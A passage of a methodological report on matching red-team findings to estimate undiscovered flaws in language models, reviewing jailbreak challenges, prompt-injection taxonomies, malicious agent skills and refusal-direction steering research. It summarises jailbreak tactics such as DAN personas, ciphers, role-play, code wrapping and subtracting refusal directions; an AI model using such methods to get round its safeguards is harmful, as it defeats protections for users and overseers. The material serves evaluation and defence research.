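One way to reduce both problems is to require more than one bad output per finding. The AI Village, a volunteer group that runs events at the DEF CON hacking conference, introduced this requirement in its second Generative Red Team challenge in August 2024, after asking for single examples of a model behaving badly a year earlier. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024), 495 participants in the second challenge submitted 200 reports on OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI.

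The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The model card set out that intent and scope, along with how well the model performs. Participants earned a bounty if their report persuaded a panel of judges that the card needed to change. AI Village's *Rubric* gave the judges three questions: whether the behaviour violated the model card, whether a published evaluation already covered it, and whether the participant had collected enough data, in a sound way, to support the claim.

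Most early reports failed because they showed only that a known kind of failure was possible. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that a system that behaves properly 99% of the time will fail about once in 100 tries, so one bad output is weak evidence of a systematic problem. After the first day, the judges offered $50 for a valid single prompt and $500 for evidence that justified changing the card. They paid more than 20 of the $50 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, and then stopped accepting jailbreaks at that level.

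The winner of the prize for best single submission describes his experience in a post for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He had eight prompts that got the model to give false legal information, many by asking about laws that did not exist, but the judges told him he needed 20. His final report showed that the model did not refuse to give legal advice, gave incorrect advice, and invented legal documents. The judges accepted this as one flaw because it showed that the model was unsuitable for a whole class of uses, though a rule that defined outputs more narrowly would have counted three.

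Matching the jailbreak reports by output can split one weakness into several findings. OLMo ran with a separate filter, WildGuard, meant to stop harmful exchanges. When the filter flagged something, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. The organisers had not expected such a permissive setting. McGregor and colleagues say that many reports directly or indirectly reflected it, but they don't give a number. Changing that one setting might have stopped attacks that produced very different harmful outputs.

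The challenge is a better source of judging rules than of data for capture–recapture. McGregor and colleagues report the number of submissions, but not how many distinct flaws the submissions revealed or how many participants found each one. The rules also discouraged overlap, since participants had little reason to report a flaw already on the card. An estimate of undiscovered flaws based on overlap between participants would therefore probably be too high. McGregor and colleagues suggest a public leaderboard of reports, partly to spare judges the work of removing duplicates. That would make matching easier, but participants' searches would no longer be independent.

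### How many flaws the winners of Anthropic's challenge used

Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge in February 2025 is a simpler case, because every participant had to get the same outputs from the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a version of Claude protected by classifiers, separate programs that block harmful prompts and replies. Participants had to get this version to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, and four got answers to all eight.

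If each question counts as one flaw, all four winners found the same eight flaws. Any two of their lists give an estimate of 8 × 8 / 8 = 8 flaws in total, which suggests that none remain undiscovered. This is true but uninformative, because Anthropic wrote the eight questions.

The published account doesn't show how many weaknesses in the classifiers the winners exploited, which is the more useful number. Anthropic judged that one winner had found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on all eight questions. Another winner's jailbreak was borderline, because it had to be changed substantially for some questions and the prompt for the last question had to include parts of the answer. The other two winners' jailbreaks did not qualify as universal. These labels describe how widely each jailbreak worked, so they don't show whether any two winners exploited the same weakness.

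Anthropic also lists the most successful strategies, which included ciphers, role-play, replacing harmful keywords with innocent ones, and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model reads). It doesn't say which winners used which strategies. The four winners could all have exploited the same weakness, or each could have exploited several. Finding out would require comparing their prompts or testing whether one fix stopped more than one winner's attacks.

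In other ways the challenge suits capture–recapture quite well. Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the week, so the population of flaws was fixed. The grader also seems to have caused few lasting errors. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for the fourth question, but Anthropic estimates that rerunning it would have changed the result of only 0.26% of all submissions, and most affected participants submitted again. This estimate doesn't show how often the grader's decisions were wrong.

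### Estimating how many theorems a model knows

Researchers have already estimated how many types of output remain unseen for subjects other than jailbreaks. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many mathematical theorems a language model could name, including those it hasn't yet mentioned. They prompted each model 30,000 times to name 20 theorems and discarded any they couldn't find in Wikipedia or two mathematical databases. They counted two names as the same theorem if both led to the same web page, as "Pythagorean theorem" and "theorem of Pythagoras" do. They did the same for diseases, using the identifiers in a medical database.

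Their method, KnowSum, predicts how many new theorems would appear if the researchers collected $t$ times as many answers again. It uses a smoothed Good–Turing estimator, a weighted sum of the numbers of theorems seen once, twice and so on:

$$\hat{N}_{\text{unseen}}(t) = \sum_{s=1}^{k} h_s f_s, \qquad h_s = -(-t)^s\, P\!\left(\text{Bin}\!\left(k, \tfrac{1}{t+1}\right) \ge s\right)$$

Here $f_s$ is the number of theorems seen exactly $s$ times, and $k$ is the highest frequency that the formula uses. The probability at the end is the chance of getting at least $s$ successes in $k$ trials, where each trial succeeds with probability $1/(t+1)$. It keeps the weights manageable. Without it, a $t$ of 100 would give theorems seen twice a weight of −10,000, and small chance variations in the data would dominate the result.

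Li, Xin and colleagues used a $t$ of 100, and a $k$ of 8 worked best for most models. With these values, the first three weights are about 7.7, −26 and 52. A ghost split off from an often-seen theorem adds about nine to the estimated total, compared with three in the earlier Chao example. Splitting a theorem seen twice into two singletons adds about 43. But splitting a theorem seen three times into one seen twice and one seen once lowers the estimate by about 70, because the weights alternate in sign. The direction of this estimator's bias therefore depends on which theorems the rule splits.

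The results for four of the nine models show how much the estimates can change the conclusions. The broader count includes laws, lemmas, formulas and similar items as well as theorems.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated theorems | All concepts seen | Estimated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 1,266 | 1,703 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 974 | 2,410 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 2,289 | 2,645 |
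| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 122 | 478 |

ChatGPT-4o named fewer theorems than ChatGPT-3.5 but has the higher estimated total on both counts. The estimates can be unstable. Gemini's estimated totals are 515 theorems and only 478 concepts, which is impossible because every theorem also counts as a concept. DeepSeek-V3's estimates have the same inconsistency, and so do a Mistral model's estimates for diseases.

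To test the method, Li, Xin and colleagues hid part of the data and predicted how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part, whereas the published totals extrapolate to 100 times the data. The test also can't detect matching errors. If the rule files one theorem under two pages, it does so in both parts of the data, so the method can correctly predict the number of new entries even when some of them are duplicates.

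The study checked the effect of grouping once, in a separate task where models invented jobs they might like or suggested uses for language models. The researchers grouped answers whose numerical representations were close together, and tried four thresholds for "close". For the six most varied models, the share of kinds already seen stayed between 20% and 25%. The estimated totals could still have changed, because if a stricter threshold doubles the number of kinds seen and the share stays the same, the estimated total doubles too. For theorems, the researchers varied which answers were valid but not which ones counted as the same.

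### Estimating how many different answers a model could give

Red-team outputs have no standard web pages or identification numbers, so a rule for grouping them would probably have to rely on meaning. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) group answers this way in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They ask a model the same question ten times and put two answers in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other. They then estimate how many different meanings the model's answers could have. A large number suggests that the model is unsure.

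Their method combines two estimators. The first multiplies the number of groups seen, $S$, by $n/(n-f_1)$, where $n$ is the number of answers and $f_1$ the number of singletons. The second treats the answers as a network, with stronger links between answers that are more likely to imply each other, and estimates the number of clusters from the network, so it doesn't need yes-or-no grouping. The method takes the larger estimate, or the second one if every answer is a singleton, because the first formula would then divide by zero.

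With only ten answers, one splitting error changes the estimate a lot. Suppose the answers fall into five groups, three of which are singletons. The first formula gives 5 × 10 / 7 ≈ 7 meanings. If a paraphrase is mistakenly given its own group, there are six groups and four singletons, and the estimate rises to 6 × 10 / 6 = 10. Taking the larger of the two estimates doesn't protect against this error, because the second estimate can raise the result but not lower it.

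Nobody knows how many meanings a model could produce, so McCabe and colleagues tested the method indirectly. They used it to correct estimates of entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread over different meanings. They compared the results from ten answers with a reference value from 100. Their correction had a lower average squared error than two simpler methods in all 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. Their estimate of the number of meanings was also among the better methods for spotting wrong answers.

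They did not test other ways of grouping the answers. They acknowledge that small differences in wording could cause missed matches and make the final estimate too high. Their good results therefore show that the correction works with one grouping rule, but not whether that rule groups the answers correctly.

Both methods count kinds of output rather than their causes. If a red team used either one on the bookshop's chatbot, it might get a good estimate of how many endings the chatbot would reveal, but not of how many disguises work. The estimate would also apply only to the kinds of prompt the team had used, since other kinds could produce a different range of outputs.

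### The case for counting outputs

For some purposes, what the model does matters more than the number of causes. McGregor and colleagues mention two incidents in which lawyers filed court documents containing cases that a chatbot had invented. Nobody was attacking the chatbot, but the false cases harmed the clients and the courts, whatever mechanism produced them. The DEF CON judges likewise didn't need to know why the model failed to respond to the report on legal advice. They changed the model card to say that the model wasn't suitable for that use.

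Laws and company policies also tend to prohibit behaviour. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that, where they apply, the true test of an attack's success is whether an expert would find that the output broke the rule. A regulator who wants to know which rules a model can be made to break needs a count of outputs. Such a count also allows comparisons between models with different internal workings, and outside testers can produce the count without access to the model's code.

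But the list of prohibited outputs has to be adequate. The DEF CON rubric notes that the "cybercrime" category in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, covers only hacking, malware and CAPTCHAs (puzzles websites use to keep out bots). Two teams could find every output in that category, and get an estimate of zero undiscovered flaws, without ever testing whether the model helps with online extortion.

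## Matching red-team findings by the similarity of prompts

Comparing prompts instead of outputs separates the limerick from the Welsh translation, because the two requests look nothing alike. Red teams usually keep their prompts, and a program can compare thousands of them with little compute. But attackers reword, translate and recombine prompts, so many different prompts can exploit the same weakness. A strict matching rule, such as requiring identical wording, will therefore mostly cause splitting errors, while a loose one, such as requiring a shared tactic, will mostly cause merging errors.

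### Identical and normalised text

The strictest rule links two findings only if their prompts match character for character. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to malicious "skills". A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a user installs to extend an AI agent, and a malicious one might steal passwords. The researchers gathered 8,414 malicious skills from 11 public sources, and removing exact copies left 7,562. When they also ignored differences in line endings, blank lines and stray spaces, but not in capitals or punctuation, they removed only 23 more, leaving 7,539.

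Nearly all of the small reduction of 23 came from matches between two sources, MalSkillBench, which contributed 3,430 distinct skills, and Agent Skill Malware, which contributed 124. They had 69 skills in common by identical text and 90 by normalised text. If they were two teams' lists, the estimated total would be about 6,160 skills under the first rule and 4,730 under the second. Neither estimate is credible, because collections that share so much text are unlikely to be independent. The number of duplicates in a whole pool is therefore a poor guide to how many matches a rule misses between two particular lists.

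Identical prompts from two red teams would raise the same doubt about independence. Two people rarely write the same paragraph by chance, so identical text usually means that both teams copied it from somewhere. The strict rule counts this copying as overlap and misses most independent rediscoveries, the matches that capture–recapture needs. Experienced teams may not even share copied text. *AI Security Leaderboard* adapted most of the published attacks it used instead of copying them, because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate widely.

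### Separating the disguise from the request

The text of a copied jailbreak also changes when the attacker uses it to ask for something else. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the exploit, the wording that gets round the model's restrictions, from the payload, the harmful request itself.

To imitate the spread of jailbreaks during 2023, they made 3,000 random draws from 76 exploits on a public website and gave each draw a different payload. A rule that compared whole prompts would count 3,000 attacks, while a rule that compared exploits would count at most 74, because two exploits were never drawn. Even 74 may be too many, since one exploit has "v2" in its name and could be a revision of another.

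In real findings, the payload first has to be separated from the rest of the prompt. Piet and colleagues used a small language model for this, which succeeded in 95% of test cases, while a larger model succeeded in 98%. If each finding has a 5% chance of a bad separation, and one bad separation is enough to prevent a match, then about 90% of true matches (0.95 × 0.95) are found. That alone would make the two-team estimate 11% too high. The real effect could be smaller, because some failures left only part of the payload in place.

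Some jailbreaks can't be separated from the output they request. Piet and colleagues excluded 1,036 prompts from one website because they were long role-plays written to get one particular kind of output. Findings like these contain no reusable exploit for a matching rule to compare.

### A shared opening

Piet and colleagues also used a looser text rule. Some jailbreaks from a second source resembled the 76 exploits. To check that the dates were consistent, the researchers treated jailbreaks as the same exploit if their first 150 characters matched. They dropped 18 jailbreaks whose dates didn't fit. They give no reason for choosing 150 characters and report no human check of the matches.

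An error had little effect there, since it meant wrongly keeping or dropping one of about 3,900 jailbreaks. The rule would be riskier for counting flaws, because it can merge different exploits that begin with the same stock phrase, or count one exploit as two if somebody adds a sentence at the front.

### Shared templates

Wang and colleagues grouped skills more broadly by comparing their templates. Their program replaced names, web addresses, file paths and similar details with placeholders. It then gave each pair of skills a score based mainly on shared three-word sequences and overall vocabulary, with smaller contributions from layout, words for actions such as reading files, and how much of one text appeared in the other. Pairs that scored at least 0.68 went into the same family, which grouped 7,539 skills into 4,588 families.

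The table shows how the matching rule changes the overlap between sources. Each figure is the share of the smaller collection that has a match in the larger one.

| Smaller collection | Larger collection | Identical text | Normalised text | Shared template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Skill Malware | MalSkillBench | 56% | 73% | 76% |
| SkillLeakBench | MalSkillBench | 31% | 31% | 49% |
| SkillSafetyBench | SkillHarm | 0% | 0% | 63% |

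If SkillSafetyBench and SkillHarm were lists of findings from two red teams, both text rules would give an overlap of zero, and the Lincoln–Petersen formula would be undefined. Under the template rule, one team would have found nearly two thirds of the other's findings.

Wang and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.68 in advance, without looking at how it affected the malware detectors they were testing, but they don't say how they chose it. To check the families, they had a language model review 72 pairs of skills, each pair from a single family, and the model classified every pair as sharing a template. No person reviewed the pairs, and none combined skills from different families, so the check can't show how many true matches the rule missed. They also warn that a family is not an attack mechanism. Unrelated skills can share standard text, and a thoroughly paraphrased copy can go unmatched.

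### How chains join dissimilar prompts

Suppose three findings in the bookshop example come from prompts for an English limerick, a Welsh limerick, and a summary in Welsh prose. The Welsh limerick resembles both of the others, but they don't resemble each other. If the program puts every linked pair in the same cluster, it counts all three findings as one flaw. This is a merging error, even though each link looked reasonable.

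Wang and colleagues used a program that builds families in this way. They flagged 15 of the 4,588 families for possible chaining. One of these is the largest family, whose 146 skills come from three sources and make up about 2% of all the skills.

Chaining could get worse as testing continues, because any new finding might bridge two separate clusters. The number of flaws on record would then fall even though the teams had found more. When Wang and colleagues added 199 skills to an earlier grouping, no existing families merged. Of the added skills, 172 matched nothing, 25 joined existing families and two formed a new family together. Red-team prompts may produce more bridges, because attackers combine techniques that have worked before.

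Requiring every finding in a cluster to resemble every other would prevent chains. But the reviewer would then have to group the Welsh limerick with either the English limerick or the Welsh prose. The Welsh limerick uses both disguises, and its wording doesn't show which one worked.

### Closeness of meaning

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program can then score how similar two prompts are, with 1 as the highest score. This can link paraphrases that share few words. But unless the payload has been removed, the score also reflects the subject of the request. Two prompts that disguise the same question in unrelated ways may then score as more similar than two prompts that use the same disguise for different questions, so different flaws get merged and single flaws get split.

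*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings to measure how varied a set of jailbreaks was, counting attacks as distinct if their similarity was below 0.75. The measure comes from WildTeaming, an earlier system that generates jailbreaks from tactics seen in real conversations. The main text of *Dataset Featurization* doesn't explain the 0.75 threshold or compare it with human judgement.

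The results suggest that the exact threshold could matter a lot. Among the first five successful attacks, the average similarity was between 0.70 and 0.74, depending on the model and the attack method. Many pairs may therefore lie close to 0.75, although an average doesn't show how widely the scores vary.

An invented example shows how this could affect an estimate. The two teams again have 40 and 30 flaws, 12 of them in common, and a program links every pair whose similarity is above a threshold. Similarity averages 0.80 for the true matches, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and 0.50 for the other 1,188 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the expected results are as follows.

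| Threshold | True matches linked | False matches linked | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10.7 | 27.0 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 8.8 | 7.4 | 74 |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 158 |
| 0.85 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 346 |

The true total is 100. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80 more than doubles the estimate, and a threshold of 0.70 gives an estimate below the number of flaws team A found alone. Allowing each flaw only one match would reduce the error at the lower thresholds.

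A threshold of 0.77 would give an estimate of about 100, but a third of the matches would be false. The threshold would also fail on longer lists, like any rule with a fixed error rate per pair. If the teams found 400 and 300 of 1,000 flaws, it would give an estimate of about 240. A threshold that worked well in another study could therefore fail badly here, even with the same embeddings and the same kind of prompt.

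The published studies don't show how large this effect is, because each reports results for only one threshold. Wang and colleagues give the number of families only for a threshold of 0.68, and Bravansky and colleagues report their main results only for 0.75.

### A shared tactic

Reviewers can also describe the tactic behind each prompt, such as posing as an authority or telling a story, and match findings with the same description. This method is less sensitive to wording, but the count depends on how broadly they describe each tactic.

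WildTeaming extracted more than 100,000 descriptions of tactics from real jailbreaks. Its data include 500 clusters covering about 85,000 of these descriptions. Bravansky and colleagues replaced the 500 clusters with 20 broader features, which their program picked from a sample of 1,000 jailbreaks. They generated new attacks by drawing four items at random from either list, and the two sets of attacks worked about equally well. Against GPT-4o, for example, the success rate was 69.2% with the 500 clusters and 71.1% with the 20 features.

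The similar success rates show that 20 descriptions are enough to write effective attacks, but the models could have more than 20 flaws, because one broad feature could cover several weaknesses that need separate fixes. As with the ten categories of harm, two busy red teams would probably find nearly all 20 features and appear to have missed almost nothing.

Most of these jailbreaks also combine several tactics, so a reviewer has to decide how many must match. Two attacks that each use four of the 20 features, chosen at random, have a 62% chance of sharing at least one. A rule that required one shared feature would therefore link most unrelated pairs, although with the 500 narrower clusters it would link only about 3% of them. A rule that required all four of the 20 features to match would link only one random pair in 4,845, but it would separate two attacks that exploited the same weakness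 and differed in one superficial feature.

Bravansky and colleagues kept only features that appeared in at least 5% of the jailbreaks, which excluded rare tactics. They suspect that this is why their attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash were less varied than WildTeaming's, since unusual patterns worked well on that model. The filter would do more harm in capture–recapture, because it would remove many of the flaws found only once or twice, which the Chao estimator depends on.

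### Recombining a few components

Describing each part of an attack separately is a more systematic way to handle combinations. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, proposes seven components:

- the harmless-looking content that carries the attack
- the route by which it reaches the model
- any method of hiding it
- the break that makes the model treat what follows as a new instruction
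- the means of overcoming refusals or misusing the model's existing permissions
- the harmful instruction
- the channel through which the attacker gets the result

Two attacks with the same pattern of components count as the same technique, even if they have no words in common.

A few options for each component produce many patterns. McHugh's scheme has two delivery routes, four settings for refusals and permissions, six classes of harmful instruction and seven return channels. These 19 options allow 2 × 4 × 6 × 7 = 336 combinations. *AI Security Leaderboard* has 67 components, which an attacker could combine into more than 100 million different jailbreaks. Counting each combination as a flaw would produce an enormous total, even if the model had only a few weaknesses.

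McHugh first requires two attacks to share a delivery route to count as the same technique, but a later definition drops this requirement. If one attacker types an instruction into a chatbot and another hides an equivalent instruction in an email that the chatbot reads, these are two techniques under the first definition and one under the second. McHugh also accepts that analysts will disagree about where one objective ends and the next begins, and he reports no test of how often they agree.

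Even perfectly labeled components don't show which part of an attack made it succeed. McHugh cites a study of attacks that combined rewording with an innocent-looking task, such as completing a table. The task alone often worked on GPT-3.5 and Claude-1, but not on the Llama-2 chat models. On GPT-3.5, two findings with the same kind of task and different rewording could reasonably count as one flaw. On Llama-2, the rewording might matter too, so the same pair of prompts could reveal one flaw in one model and two in another.

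*AI Security Leaderboard* offers a partial way to tell which components matter. Its testers assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random and compared the success rates with and without each component. Some components made little difference or reduced success. A matching rule that weighted these as heavily as the effective ones would cause splitting errors.

The testers also had an experienced red-teamer design 500 jailbreaks from the same components. Against Grok 4.5, the random set produced 63 jailbreaks that worked on at least 75% of the requests in some subject area, and the expert set produced 385. Both sets had their highest success rates against the same models and in the same subject areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over ten combinations. The testers conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and didn't find new kinds of weakness. That is plausible, since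 both sets used the same components, but the correlation is only indirect evidence because two different weaknesses could, for example, both be worst in chemistry.

### Discounting similar jailbreaks instead of matching them

FAR.AI, which publishes *AI Security Leaderboard*, uses its correction for similar jailbreaks to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to find one widely effective jailbreak. The share of components that two candidates $u$ and $v$ have in common is their Jaccard similarity:

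$$\rho_{uv} = \frac{|P^*(u) \cap P^*(v)|}{|P^*(u) \cup P^*(v)|}$$

Here $P^*(u)$ is the set of components in $u$, leaving out those that every candidate shares. The effective number of distinct candidates, or effective sample size, is then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_v w_v\right)^2}{\sum_u \sum_v w_u w_v \rho_{uv}}$$

The weight $w_v$ is the estimated chance that a candidate passes both a cheap initial test and a full one.

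Suppose three candidates against the bookshop's chatbot all begin with the same polite greeting, which the method ignores. The first uses verse and a claim to be a librarian. The second uses both of these and Welsh. The third hides the request in a computer program. The first two share two of three components, so their similarity is 2/3, and the third has a similarity of zero to both. With equal weights of 1, the effective sample size is

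$$\frac{3^2}{3 + 2 \times \frac{2}{3}} = \frac{9}{4.33} \approx 2.1$$

After the correction for similarity, the three candidates count as about 2.1 distinct ones, so FAR.AI's method would multiply the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak by 3 / 2.1 ≈ 1.4.

The effective sample size measures the variety among candidates that the testers already have. Testers can't use it to estimate the total number of flaws, because it doesn't measure how often separate searches find the same flaw. A hundred equally weighted candidates with nothing in common have an effective sample size of 100 whether the model has 100 flaws or 10,000.

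The effective sample size can be lower than the number of flaws already found. If the testers have three unrelated, equally weighted candidates and add seven copies of the first, the effective sample size falls from 3 to 10² / (8² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.5, although all three flaws are still there. Unequal weights can also lower it. In the bookshop example, reducing the third candidate's weight to 0.1 lowers it from 2.1 to 1.3. The lower figure is reasonable for estimating an attacker's costs, since a jailbreak that rarely passes the tests is little use, but it would be wrong for counting flaws.

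The method still requires the tester to decide what counts as a match, but now when listing components. If the tester had recorded the verse as a limerick in the first candidate and a haiku in the second, the candidates would share only one of four components. Their similarity would fall to 1/4, and the effective sample size would rise to about 2.6. FAR.AI checked how its cost estimates change with several other settings, such as the size of the initial test, but not with how finely it divides the components.

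## Matching red-team findings by internal mechanism

A model's internal processing might show why an attack worked, which the attack's wording doesn't. *NeuroBreak* (2025) uses the term "jailbreak mechanisms" for the internal processes through which attacks get past a model's safety mechanisms. A matching rule based on mechanism counts two findings as one flaw if both attacks get past the safety mechanisms through the same internal process.

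In the bookshop example, the chatbot might answer the request in Welsh because it doesn't recognize that the request is about the ending of a detective novel. It might recognize that the limerick request is forbidden but answer anyway, because something about verse stops it from refusing. These would be two flaws, but if both disguises keep the chatbot from recognizing the request as forbidden, they may exploit a single flaw, even though the prompts look nothing alike.

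### Activations, directions and steering

A language model divides text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token.

Some concepts correspond roughly to a direction, which is a particular pattern of change across these numbers. To find a direction for refusal, researchers average the activations for requests that the model should refuse, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract:

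$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model runs can make the model refuse a harmless request, and subtracting it can make the model answer a harmful one. Researchers call this steering. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict, for example, whether an attack will succeed. Steering is better evidence of cause because it changes what the model does, while an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain information about the outcome.

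### A vector for each type of jailbreak

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, used steering to test whether different jailbreaks work the same way. They combined 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests and tried them on four open chat models: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each type that worked well on a model, they calculated a jailbreak vector, which is the average difference between a request's activations with and without the jailbreak, at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer.

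The jailbreaks ranged from role-play to meaningless strings of characters found by an algorithm, but the cosine similarities between their vectors were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Ball and colleagues then took 20 successful attacks of each type and subtracted each vector in turn from the model's activations. Depending on the vector and the model, an average of 0% to 14% of the attacks still worked. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% of them working, and sometimes the others failed because the reply was garbled, not because the model refused.

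One of the jailbreak types hid the harmful request among requests for a sonnet, a limerick and a haiku. Subtracting its vector left at most 4% of attacks working on any of the four models. Adding jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests produced harmful answers in 27% to 93% of cases, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

Ball and colleagues concluded that the jailbreaks share a common component. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from seven attack methods and five models. In its analysis, jailbreaks weakened the parts of the model that promote refusal and strengthened the parts that promote agreement.

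A common component doesn't mean that the jailbreaks exploit the same flaw. Suppose each jailbreak vector is the sum of a shared part $s$ and a part $u_i$ of its own, with all the parts perpendicular and the $u_i$ equally long. The cosine similarity of any two vectors is then

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{|s|^2}{|s|^2 + |u|^2}$$

When two jailbreaks' vectors have a similarity of 0.5, the part they share is as long as the part that is separate to each. Subtracting one vector also cancels the shared part of the other, which may be enough to restore the refusal even if the vectors have nothing else in common. Some of the shared part may be unrelated to safety, because most jailbreaks add instructions to a plain request and the vectors include any effect of adding instructions.

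### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found more evidence of differences. They built a set of 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, and ran it on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes to predict from the model's activations on the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear, using a weighted sum of the activations, and others could combine them in more complicated ways.

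The probes were more than 80% accurate on familiar attack methods for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then trained new probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out one method each time. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70% and often below the 50% expected from guessing, except on a Mistral model without explicit safety training, where the probes transferred better. Kirch and colleagues infer that different jailbreaks rely on different features, many of them non-linear.

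The inference is plausible, but the probes could have failed for other reasons. A probe can do well on familiar attacks by learning to identify each method and how often it works, which doesn't help with a new method. On some models, the probes also had few successful attacks to learn from. On Llama 3.2 3B, the median method worked on about 6 of the 300 requests (2%) and the best on about 42 (14%). Far more attacks succeeded on Mistral, which may be another reason its probes transferred better.

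A probe's threshold may not carry over to new prompts either. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe with a threshold chosen to block 1% of ordinary instructions blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in another collection.

More recent work shows that some probes do transfer. *BASIS* (2026) trained each probe on one of six kinds of prompt injection, using Qwen3-8B, and the probes worked well on the other five. But they detected whether an injection was present, not whether it would succeed. A probe can therefore give similar results for two attacks that don't defeat the safeguards in the same way.

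Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there might be universal features their probes couldn't detect. Their results are also compatible with Ball and colleagues', because different features of a prompt could all lead to the same final step, in which the model fails to refuse. Steering could then reverse that step for every attack, while a probe trained on the features of one attack would fail on another.

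### One refusal direction or several

If refusal depended on a single direction, every successful jailbreak would have to weaken it, and matching by mechanism might put them all in one group. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats the number of directions as an open question. It notes that Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that one vector can control refusal, but Wollschläger and colleagues later found several independent directions.

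Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, help explain how both results can hold. They calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't do. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet steering along any of the 11 had nearly the same effect. On Gemma 2 9B, it made the model refuse 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

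Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. On Gemma, removing the direction for any one kind reversed at most 14% of refusals, while removing a direction from all 11 kinds reversed 81%. On Qwen 7B, removing some of the directions for one kind reversed up to 74%. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations into simpler features and found a core that many kinds of refusal share, plus features specific to particular styles or subjects. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety have separate directions, but that adding either generally makes the model refuse more.

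*Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that refusal information in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model is spread over many dimensions, based on a steering vector in which many of the numbers are sizeable. This doesn't show that the model uses more than one direction for refusal, because a single direction can involve thousands of numbers.

In models that write out their reasoning before answering, activations only partly explain refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that steering worked less well when the model's written reasoning stayed the same, and that reasoning from a steered run could influence refusal after the steering had stopped. Comparing two jailbreaks only by their activations on the prompt could therefore miss how they work.

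Joad and colleagues compared kinds of refusal rather than kinds of attack, so we can't infer the number of flaws from the number of refusal directions. Several flaws could weaken the same direction, and a single flaw could weaken more than one.

### Similar activations

Comparing the activations that prompts produce is the most direct way to match findings by mechanism, but it can merge attacks that have different causes and the same final effect. An attack can keep a model from recognizing that a request is harmful, or from refusing a request it has recognized as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. A reviewer who compares only the refusal direction can mistake such an attack for one that hides the harm.

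*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the refusal and harmfulness directions for three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. DAN, which assigns the model a persona without rules, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, suppressed harmfulness but not refusal. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, suppressed both. These differences suggest that the three attacks work through different mechanisms.

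The grouping depends on which token and layer the researchers examine. In the activations for the model's reply, DAN and PAIR fell into the same group and only CodeAttack stood apart, so a reviewer could count two flaws instead of three. The harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular at layer 27 but much more alike at layer 12, where the three attacks would be harder to tell apart.

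Comparing the most active features can also miss the relevant ones. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) points out that a jailbreak may work by keeping a safety feature inactive. Two attacks that switch off different safety features could look alike to a reviewer who compares only active features.

Red-team findings also contain less information than the data in these studies. A jailbreak vector is an average over many requests that use the same disguise, but a finding may be a single prompt. The request's subject would then affect the comparison, as it does with embeddings, unless the reviewer applied the disguise to many other requests.

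### Stopping both attacks with one intervention

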